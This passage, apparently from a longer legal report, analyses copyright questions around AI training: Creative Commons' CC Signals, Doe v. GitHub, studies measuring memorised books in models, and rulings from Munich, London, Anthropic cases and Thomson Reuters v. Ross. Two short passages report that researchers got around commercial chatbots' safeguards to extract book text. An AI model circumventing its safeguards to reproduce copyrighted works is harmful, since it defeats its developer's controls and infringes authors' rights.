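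ShareAlike is still useful against more traditional forms of reuse. According to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025), the academic Martin Paul Eve doubts that the law will protect scholars' work from being used in training, but he sees ShareAlike as a potentially powerful way to stop large publishers from putting adapted open work into closed books. A publisher that translates an open textbook has clearly made an adaptation, so the condition is easier to enforce against that publisher than against a model developer.

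### CC Signals

Creative Commons has tried to restore some reciprocity outside its licences. In June 2025, Creative Commons launched CC Signals, a proposed set of machine-readable requests to AI developers, with a first test version due that November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a creator could attach up to two of four requests to a file:

- Credit the content, at least by citing the training dataset.
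- Compensate the creator with money or help in kind.
- Contribute to the wider community that produced the content.
- Use the file only in open-source models.

The original plan relied on developers choosing to respect these requests. In December 2025, Creative Commons was preparing a pilot on Mozilla's data-sharing platform to test ways of giving them some legal force. The organisation publicly changed course in April 2026. Its *Update on CC Signals* reported direct and consistent feedback that preferences without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power".

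Creative Commons had also considered rewriting its licences. It decided against this partly because the licences cover only copyright and related rights, and it does not let licensors add restrictions beyond those rights. Reusers depend on the terms being the same everywhere. Its supporters were also divided, since some regard any attempt to control AI uses outside copyright as a betrayal of openness, while others think such control is essential. A clause against training would have had limited effect anyway, because it could not bind someone who does not need permission to train on the work.

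*From Signals to Infrastructure* (May 2026) describes a plan for a different kind of tool, in which libraries, archives and other custodians would set legally enforceable terms for access to their collections. Heavy bulk users would face more conditions, and public-interest uses would face none. Creative Commons also decided that attribution should be a requirement, beginning with systems that retrieve identifiable documents to answer a question.

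Such terms are a contract, like a website's terms of use, so they can bind someone even when their copying is fair use. But a developer who gets the same text from another source may never have agreed to them. Creative Commons held a meeting in Chicago on 2 and 3 November 2026 to refine the first legal tool, and now plans a test version for early 2027.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

In 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on public GitHub projects. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name, copyright notice and licence text that most open-source licences require. A January order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) quotes their description of one suggestion as "a nearly verbatim reproduction".

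The programmers relied on the requirement for notices, which appears in 11 of the licences that GitHub offers its users. They did not claim that training itself infringed their copyright. Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023), a law firm's commentary, explains that open-source licences generally do not restrict how people use the code.

Their claim about the missing notices relied on section 1202(b), the copyright statute's rule against removing such information. It appeals to people who publish online because the statute sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and most courts do not require the owner to have registered the work. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in 2024, finding that the programmers had not identified a "single example" of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work (Law360, *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*). District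 courts disagreed about whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy, and he allowed an appeal before the rest of the case had finished (Venable, *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce their code. Their claim failed because, by their own account, the tools generated new works that had never contained the notices. By this reasoning, cutting the poet's name off a photocopied poem counts as removing it, but writing the poem out from memory without the name does not, though it may still infringe the copyright in the poem.

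The court did not decide whether the companies removed notices while preparing their training data. It treated the programmers as having given up that argument, explaining that the "complaint is not about training" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*). Someone could still bring that claim over cleaning steps like MathPile's, which deleted the footer from Wikipedia articles. They would also have to prove that whoever removed the information had reason to know this would help or hide infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by book authors, a district judge rejected a claim of this kind because he had found the training to be fair use, which left no infringement to hide.

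The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision. Mullin (2026) wrote in the foundation's article, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, that the programmers were trying to turn a narrow law into a new source of liability. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, told Vaughan-Nichols that it is "very easy to overread this decision". She noted that the court had left open whether generating the code might be infringement.

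The appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols in September 2026 that the claim over the open-source licences was still before the district court. That claim could succeed even if the copying was fair use, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract. The companies can argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that merely repeats a copyright claim.

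A win for the programmers would be of limited use to Wikipedia's contributors, because the Creative Commons licences have a clause that sets their conditions aside when a copyright exception applies, and the MIT software licence has no such clause.

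## Does a trained model contain copies of its training text?

If a model's weights hold protected text, they may themselves be a copy of it, even after the developer deletes the pretraining corpus, in which case anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. Fair use could excuse the copying a company did during training without excusing the copies in the weights. American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which could mean destroying the model.

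The answer also determines how far ShareAlike extends, because the condition can reach a published model only if the weights are adapted material.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but one had memorised a few books almost entirely. The researchers concluded that both sides in American lawsuits oversimplify, since owners tend to describe language models as giant copy machines and developers say that the weights contain only statistical patterns.

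### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers take a passage they know or suspect was in the training data and split it in two. They give the model the first part and calculate how likely it is to continue with the exact words of the second. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they can multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens instead of running the model thousands of times and counting exact matches.

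Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper's daughter collected broken umbrellas." A researcher gives a model the first four words and looks up the probabilities it assigns to the last three. This example treats each word as one token, and its probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Model that never processed the novel | Model that memorised the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| collected | 0.2% | 90% |
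| broken | 1% | 95% |
| umbrellas | 0.5% | 98% |
| All three in order | 0.00001% | 84% |

The first model would produce the author's ending about once in ten million attempts, and the second would produce it about five times in six.

Three words are too few for a test, because a model can easily predict a common phrase. Cooper and colleagues used openings and continuations of 50 tokens each. To have a good chance of reproducing a continuation of that length, a model must give nearly every correct token a very high probability. If it gives each one a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token the chance is about 61%, and at 50% it is less than one in a quadrillion.

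Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of producing the exact continuation was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They covered a whole book by testing a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated the share of a book's characters that fell inside at least one continuation above a chosen probability.

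To check that the method did not mistake good guesses for memorisation, they also ran it on four books published in 2025, too late to be in the training data of Meta's Llama models. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these novels, the most predictable of the other passages had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

In another check, they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four small areas of the book passed, including quotations from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably memorised these from other sources. An author who finds that a model has memorised a quotation in their book therefore can't assume that the developer copied the book.

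### Which books the models had memorised

All 200 books came from Books3, the unauthorised collection in the Pile. Cooper and colleagues chose half at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The table gives results for the first *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs. Each figure is the share of the book that a model would continue word for word with at least the stated probability.

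| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

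The developers trained all three models on Books3, so a court cannot tell from a book's presence in the corpus whether a model memorised it. An average across books would not show this either. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, which would support a developer's claim that memorisation is a rare bug, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Copyright claims concern particular works, so Orwell's publisher would have a strong argument and Kadrey a weak one. This variation also makes it harder for authors to sue together as a class, at least over what the model contains.

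Even 0.38% of a 90,000-word novel is about 340 words, though part of that may be a copyright notice or a famous quotation.

These measurements prompt the model with real text from the book before every continuation, so they don't show whether someone without the book could extract it. Cooper and colleagues tested this with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B. Starting from only the first few words of the first chapter, they generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

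It is harder to say how likely a continuation must be before it should matter legally. A probability of 0.1% is good scientific evidence of memorisation, but a judge might not worry about a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts. Later work by some of the same researchers weakens this argument, because it found that a model run with a fixed, non-random setting can often produce such passages almost verbatim on the first attempt.

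Companies usually add safeguards to the chatbots they sell. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with direct requests for text from a book, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The researchers could not always extract a book. A safeguard that blocks such requests reduces the number of infringing outputs but doesn't remove text from the weights. It would therefore help a company more against a claim about outputs than against a claim that the model is a copy.

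### *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled within a week of each other on whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, won against OpenAI. In London, the photo agency Getty Images lost this part of its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

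| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Regional Court of Munich | High Court, London |
| Works | Lyrics by nine German songwriters | Photographs |
| Owner's argument about the model | It contains the lyrics | Making it involved copying the photographs |
| Ruling | Memorised lyrics are copies inside the model | The model is not an infringing copy |
| Appeal | Pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich | Court of Appeal hearing scheduled for November 2026 |

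GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to a law firm's summary, Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the evidence also included token probabilities "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence for books.

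The court found infringement in both the model and the chatbot's answers, and it rejected OpenAI's main defence, the European exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception covered the copies made to build the training dataset, but not the training of the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany (case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). The storage order could be difficult to follow, because a company cannot delete one song from a model's weights as it would delete a file.

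In July 2026, the same court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. That case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, notes that the ruling is not yet final.

During the trial over Stable Diffusion, Getty withdrew its claim over the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. That left a claim over importing and distributing the finished model. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making the model had involved copying Getty's photographs.

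Getty did not argue that the model contained copies of its photographs, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and she found that the weights had never contained or stored the photographs. On her reading, a model is not an infringing copy just because infringing copies were used to train it.

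The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that particular lyrics could be recovered from the model, whereas the London court was deciding whether a model that does not contain the works could still be an infringing copy. A British claimant with evidence like GEMA's could still argue that a language model contains its text.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal and wrote that the appeal had a "real prospect of success", according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the November hearing. If Getty wins, a developer who trained a model abroad on unlicensed copies could face liability for importing it into Britain, even if the model had memorised nothing. Neither case binds an American court.

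### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The closest American counterpart to GEMA's case is a suit by Universal, Concord, ABKCO and other music publishers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the lyrics to 499 songs. On 23 March 2026, the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee, of the federal district court in northern California, for summary judgment on part of the case. They argued that Anthropic had infringed copyright by training Claude on the lyrics and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). They also asked her to reject fair use for both.

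Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. It said it had trained Claude on the lyrics along with a vast amount of other copyrighted material, and that this was fair use. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) adds that the company blamed users for any outputs containing lyrics. American law generally holds people directly liable only for copies they themselves cause, so if a user who asks for a song is the one making the copy, the publishers would need another basis for holding Anthropic responsible.

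Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. In August, the publishers replied that this claim defeats its fair-use defence (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Their reasoning is presumably that someone who did not need a work would have trouble justifying copying it. They also argued that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the songs. But if Anthropic now says the lyrics were valuable for training, it strengthens the publishers' case that it should have paid for them.

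Lee held a day-long hearing on 21 October. She seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to divide up the case. At another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

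Those categories could decide which side wins each part of the case. If a user asks for the words of a famous song and gets all of them, the output can replace a licensed lyrics site, unlike one that borrows a line when the user asked for a new song about a dog. A judge could treat these outputs differently and still find that the training behind both was fair.

No ruling on the motions over the 499 songs had appeared by early December 2026. The publishers are also seeking $3 billion in a separate suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A ruling in that suit on 4 November dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

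### ShareAlike for datasets, models and outputs

*Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) examines how ShareAlike would apply at each stage of building and using a model, mainly under European Union law. Szkalej and Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, consider new material to be adapted material if it still contains protected creative choices from the licensed text, even if it is not original enough for its own copyright. A short extract can be enough, because the EU's highest court has held that eleven words may be protected if they reflect the author's own creative choices.

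A public dataset of Wikipedia articles plainly contains protected text. It may count as adapted material, or only as the original text in a new technical format. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that this makes little practical difference, because either way the publisher must keep the licence notice with the text and may not add restrictions. They also suggest that a publisher who drops the licence can create a problem for everyone who trains on the dataset, since the European mining exceptions require lawful access to the text. If they are right, the missing licence labels that Jewitt and colleagues traced could do legal harm to developers who never saw the original terms.

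Models are harder to classify. Szkalej and Senftleben thought that in most cases the weights would contain no protected traces of any particular work, so ShareAlike would not apply to them. But for famous works that a crawler finds repeatedly, they suggested that a judge might require the developer to prove that the model does not contain the work. They still considered memorisation too uncertain a basis for routinely enforcing ShareAlike.

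They wrote this in June 2024, before the Munich ruling and the study of 200 books. The study broadly supports their view that most works leave little recoverable text, but it also shows that much more than a few famous lines can be recovered from some works.

Szkalej and Senftleben also raised the more basic objection that creating a model may not involve reproduction at all if the model can evoke a work the way a person pictures an object, rather than retrieving it from a store of copies. This comparison works for a model that has learned what detective stories are like, but it is less convincing for Llama 3.1 and *Harry Potter*. A person who knows a book by heart can't give that memory to thousands of strangers, whereas Meta published the model's weights as files that anyone could duplicate.

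CC BY-SA places no conditions on a chatbot's answer that takes only ideas or style from Wikipedia, but an answer that repeats protected sentences can be adapted material under the licence. A user who posts such an answer online may infringe copyright without knowing where the sentences came from. Szkalej and Senftleben think the company running the chatbot could share responsibility under European law, by analogy with rulings against The Pirate Bay and against a seller of media players preloaded with links to illegal streams. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

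### Two options for the commons

Szkalej and Senftleben described two options for Creative Commons and its users. They could continue to let copyright exceptions override the licences, which leaves developers free to train wherever an exception applies but gives ShareAlike almost no role in AI. Or they could use copyright to bargain with developers. European law lets owners opt out of the general mining exception, and they could then offer a new licence that permits training on certain conditions.

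Under such a licence, a developer would have to release the model on ShareAlike terms. The developer might also have to require anyone who builds a chatbot with the model to impose the same terms on users, for example by having the chatbot refuse to answer until they agree. Because these duties come from a contract, they would apply even if neither the model nor the answer contained any protected text. The commons could instead ask only for open models, not open outputs.

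The contract plan has several weaknesses, most of which Szkalej and Senftleben acknowledge:

- Developers may prefer other text that comes without these duties.
- Someone who receives an answer from a user, and never agreed to the contract, may be free to ignore it.
- If ShareAlike text is only a small part of a corpus, an owner will have trouble proving that it contributed to a model or an answer.
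- Owners cannot opt out of the separate European exception for scientific research.
- The current licences' clause on exceptions could undermine an opt-out written into the licence itself.

Creative Commons has since left its licences unchanged. Its planned access terms for large collections include part of the contract idea, but they would not change the terms of articles that Wikipedia's contributors have already published.

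### What follows for a model trained on Wikipedia

Suppose an American company trains a model on Wikipedia and other sources, then publishes the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. If fair use covers the training but not the publication, the company has to consider what the weights contain.

The 200-book study did not test Wikipedia, but a model may well memorise popular articles, because many websites copy them and repeated text is easier to memorise. Removing duplicates before training should reduce the risk. Copyright does not protect a memorised date or formula, and short factual sentences may have little protection.

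If the model holds a protected passage word for word, and publishing the weights shares the passage, the company would need to credit the article. It could probably do this with a link and a licence notice in the model's documentation. It would also have to exempt the passage from its ban on commercial use, because CC BY-SA does not let anyone add such a restriction.

It is much less certain whether the company would have to put the whole model under CC BY-SA. An exact copy of a passage seems to be the original text in a different format, which the licence does not count as adapted material. A Wikipedia editor could reply that training transforms the passage by mixing it into billions of weights. The courts in Munich and London did not have to decide this. Even if the editor is right, an American court would be more likely to award damages or stop the company distributing the model than to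 order its release under CC BY-SA. The damages might be small, since few editors register their contributions.

A company that keeps the weights private avoids these questions about the model, though its chatbot may still return protected sentences. Whether or not it releases the weights, the company can look for memorised passages more easily than an outsider because it has the corpus. The book study used 394 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one processor running for a day), so checking every Wikipedia article would be expensive, but checking a few thousand popular ones should be affordable. Finding no memorised passages would not prove that the model contains no protected text. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama longer openings, they found memorised passages that the shorter ones had missed.

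## Is training on copyrighted text a transformative use?

Developers copy text to train a model, even if the model memorises none of it. Whether fair use excuses that copying depends heavily on the first factor, the purpose of the use. Courts mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap group's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman".

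Federal courts have reached opposite results on AI training. In June 2025, a district judge found that training the Claude models on books was transformative and fair. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected fair use for a legal search engine. The products and the reasons for copying were very different.

### Copying that nobody reads

HathiTrust is a digital library where American universities store scans of their books. By the time of *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), it held more than ten million works, many of them still in copyright. Anyone could search the full text, but for most copyrighted books the results showed only page numbers and how often the term appeared on each page. A federal appeals court held that copying the books to make them searchable was transformative, because a list of page numbers serves a different purpose from the book.

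The same court went further in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Judge Pierre Leval held that Google's book search and the snippets it showed users were both fair use, although Google was a business and had copied every book in full. Google had scanned more than 20 million books. A search returned at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. The authors' researchers tried for weeks to piece books together and never got more than 16% of one.

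Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, calls copying of this kind non-expressive use. Copyright gives authors control over the communication of their original expression to the public. If only a machine processes a copy, and nobody receives the expression in it, the copying does not interfere with that control. Someone who wants to count how often British novelists of the 1990s wrote "whilst" has to copy their novels, but nobody owns the count because it is a fact about the novels.

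In his article *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), Sag applies this reasoning to training. A developer who trains a model on ten thousand detective novels does not deliver those novels to readers. Training adjusts the model's weights to reflect patterns across all of them, such as which words tend to follow "the inspector" and how late in the story the murderer confesses. Copyright does not protect these patterns. Sag's argument depends on the model not reproducing the expression in particular works. He warns that this is most likely with text or images that appear many times in the training data, and with popular characters such as Snoopy.

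*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) helps developers with another problem, which is that models generate text that competes with human writing. Accolade copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, then sold games that competed with Sega's. A federal appeals court still found the copying fair. If the principle extends beyond software, a developer may copy books to learn how prose works and then sell a product that writes new prose.

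### What a model learns from good writing

Counting the words in a novel discards nearly everything that makes it worth reading, but training a language model on it preserves much more. The model learns how writers choose words, order them in a sentence and connect one paragraph to the next. The U.S. Copyright Office argued in its 2025 study that these choices are the essence of written expression, so it declined to treat the training of language models as non-expressive. Developers' choice of data supports the Office's view, because they seek out well-edited books even though they could teach a model basic grammar from badly written web pages.

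But a writer can learn from expression without copying it. Short sentences in a fight scene and cliffhangers at the ends of chapters are techniques that any novelist may borrow from another. Sag's argument is therefore convincing for a model that retains only techniques, but much weaker for a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised most of the first *Harry Potter* book.

The comparison with Google Books also becomes weaker once people use the model, because a chatbot can do some of the same jobs as books. Someone who searches Google Books for advice on a weak beehive gets a snippet and the title of a book to buy or borrow, while someone who asks a chatbot gets the advice itself. That user no longer needs a beekeeping manual, even if the chatbot hasn't copied a sentence from one.

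### *Warhol* and the purpose of a particular use

The Supreme Court strengthened this objection in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of images from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another image from the series to a magazine's publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

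The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning by turning Prince into an icon. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that this wasn't enough. It looked at the particular use Goldsmith complained about, which was licensing a picture of Prince to a magazine for a story about him. Goldsmith licensed her photographs for the same purpose. When two uses have highly similar purposes and the later one is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. The Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the series or hang it in a museum.

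Under *Warhol*, a developer cannot win the first factor just by showing that a model's text is new. It has to explain what the copying was for, and the answer depends on how broadly a court describes the use. Training a model has a very different purpose from reading a novel for pleasure, but if the court considers the finished product, a chatbot that writes bedtime stories has much the same purpose as a book of them. The Copyright Office took the product into account and still concluded that training a general model on a large and varied corpus will often be transformative, though it thought this less likely when a developer trains a model to produce material that appeals to the same audience as the originals.

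### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Anthropic had built a central library from millions of books. It had downloaded some from pirate libraries and bought others in print, then cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Engineers then copied selected books from the library for training.

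In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's copying of books to train Claude was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". The writers who sued had argued that Claude memorised their books, and Alsup assumed for the purpose of the ruling that the trained models retained compressed copies. He also accepted that Anthropic wanted the books for the quality of their writing. In his view, neither point made the use less transformative, because the purpose was to generate new text.

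Alsup compared Claude to a person who reads in order to write. People pay when they first get a book, but he thought it would be unthinkable to charge them again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own work.

Comparing training to human reading explains why authors cannot own what a reader learns, but it doesn't fully explain why a developer may make copies, because reading a borrowed book involves no copying. The Copyright Office pointed out that a student who photocopied every book in a library for her own education could not count on fair use. The comparison is most useful for separating copying a book, which its author can object to, from learning from it, which the author cannot.

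The ruling also depended on the writers not having alleged that Claude gave any user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this, which Alsup likened to Google's limits on snippets. He added that the writers would have had a different case if users had received infringing text. Someone suing today could make that allegation with more confidence, since researchers reported in 2026 that they had extracted book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by getting around its safeguards.

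Alsup dealt separately with the pirated library copies, and the parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training. Two days after Alsup's ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also found training highly transformative, but he put more weight on market harm.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled in a case about a product much simpler than a language model. The case involved Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

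Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross still needed examples of good and bad answers, so it paid a company called LegalEase for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explains that the memos' drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the editors' matching of headnotes to passages as well as from their wording.

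Ross converted the memos into numbers and trained its software to recognise which passages answered a question. The finished tool returned text from public judicial opinions rather than generating its own, and it never showed anyone a headnote.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a case in a Delaware district court, Judge Stephanos Bibas first ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide most of the fair-use dispute. As the August 2024 trial approached, he studied the material again, postponed the trial and asked for new arguments. He then rejected fair use without a trial (Bibas, 2025).

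He had compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the opinions, and found that 2,243 had plainly been the source of a question. The real texts are sealed, so he made up an example from a Supreme Court sentence about originality. In his example, the headnote shortens the sentence slightly, and the memo question is the headnote with "Does" in front and a question mark at the end.

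The harder issue for Bibas was that Ross had used the headnotes only at an intermediate step. In 2023 he had relied on *Sega* and a similar case about Sony's PlayStation, in which companies copied programs to build something else. By 2025 he had decided these cases didn't apply. They concerned computer code, which is mostly functional, and the companies had to copy it to reach the unprotected ideas inside. Ross, by contrast, could have written its own questions, or paid LegalEase to write them without using headnotes.

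The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. The table compares the three rulings on each factor. The summary of the appeals court's reasoning is based on Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), a commentary on the decision.

| Factor | Bibas, 2023 | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Left to the jury | Against Ross: a commercial use to build a competing research tool | Against Ross: "minimally transformative, at best" |
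| Kind of work | Leaned towards Ross | For Ross: headnotes are not very creative | Slightly for Ross: headnotes are published and largely factual |
| Amount | Leaned towards Ross | For Ross: its users never received a headnote | Against Ross: it took more than it needed |
| Market | Left to the jury | Against Ross: it meant to replace Westlaw and could affect a market for training data | Against Ross: it was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market |

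On the first factor, the appeal court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers. But Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helped people find the law, which was also Westlaw's purpose in using them. Google Books could lead a reader to buy the book it had copied, whereas Ross wanted law firms to leave Westlaw, and some did.

The court distinguished *Sega* much as Bibas had. The memo writers used headnotes because doing so made it easy to frame questions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

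Ross also argued that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that Ross didn't need any of them because it had the judicial opinions. The 0.08% figure fits the 21,787 headnotes in the wider lawsuit, while the 2,243 in this ruling are about 0.008%.

Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), thought that Bibas had confused the first factor with the fourth. Whether two products compete is normally part of the analysis of market harm, and considering it under purpose as well counts it twice. The criticism has some force, since no lawyer could read Ross's training memos in place of Westlaw. But the Supreme Court linked the two factors in *Warhol*, reasoning that a use with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. Bibas extended that reasoning from competition between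 pictures to competition between research services.

### Why UpCodes won and Ross lost

According to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026), Ross's lawyer opened the oral argument on 11 June 2026 by telling the judges that their court's decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, issued unanimously on 7 April, required them to rule for Ross. Judge Restrepo soon interrupted to ask about market harm.

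*ross intelligence*, a page about the litigation on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes how UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, republished building codes that some places have adopted as law. The American Society for Testing and Materials, which writes technical standards, sued UpCodes, and the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes on fair use. Like Ross, UpCodes was a young company that copied private organisations' text to help people find the law.

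UpCodes had a stronger reason than Ross to copy the particular text it used, even though UpCodes showed copyrighted text to the public and Ross did not. A builder has to comply with the exact words of a code, and a paraphrase could get the width of a staircase wrong. If the copyright owner could stop others from publishing those words, it would control access to the law. A lawyer who can't see a Westlaw headnote can still read the opinion it summarises. Ross had a reason to want a set of legal questions, but they didn't have to come from Westlaw's headnotes.

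This explanation also fits *Warhol*, which allows a copier to rely on another justification even when the two purposes are similar. It counts against the simplest form of the theory of non-expressive use, which holds that keeping the copied text from readers is enough for fair use. Ross would have won easily under that theory.

### Two readings of the *Ross* decision

Authors Alliance, a non-profit for writers who want their work to be widely available, and the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had filed briefs on opposite sides of the appeal, and they drew opposite lessons from the ruling. Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine and harmed fair use. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, treated the court's reasoning as a warning to companies that make language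 models in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

The merger doctrine concerns whether the headnotes can be copyrighted at all. When there are only a few ways to state an idea, copyright doesn't protect the wording, because protecting it would give the owner control of the idea. Westlaw tells its editors to summarise a point of law accurately, generally to follow the court's language, and to stay within 800 characters where possible. That leaves them fewer choices than most writers have. Bibas replied that there are many ways to express a point of law.

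The merger objection is strongest for headnotes that repeat an opinion almost word for word. Bibas thought even these were original, comparing the editor to a sculptor who decides which marble to cut away. The Third Circuit did not decide that point, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy. Bibas had picked them partly because their wording differed from the opinions, so merger is harder to argue for them than for headnotes in general.

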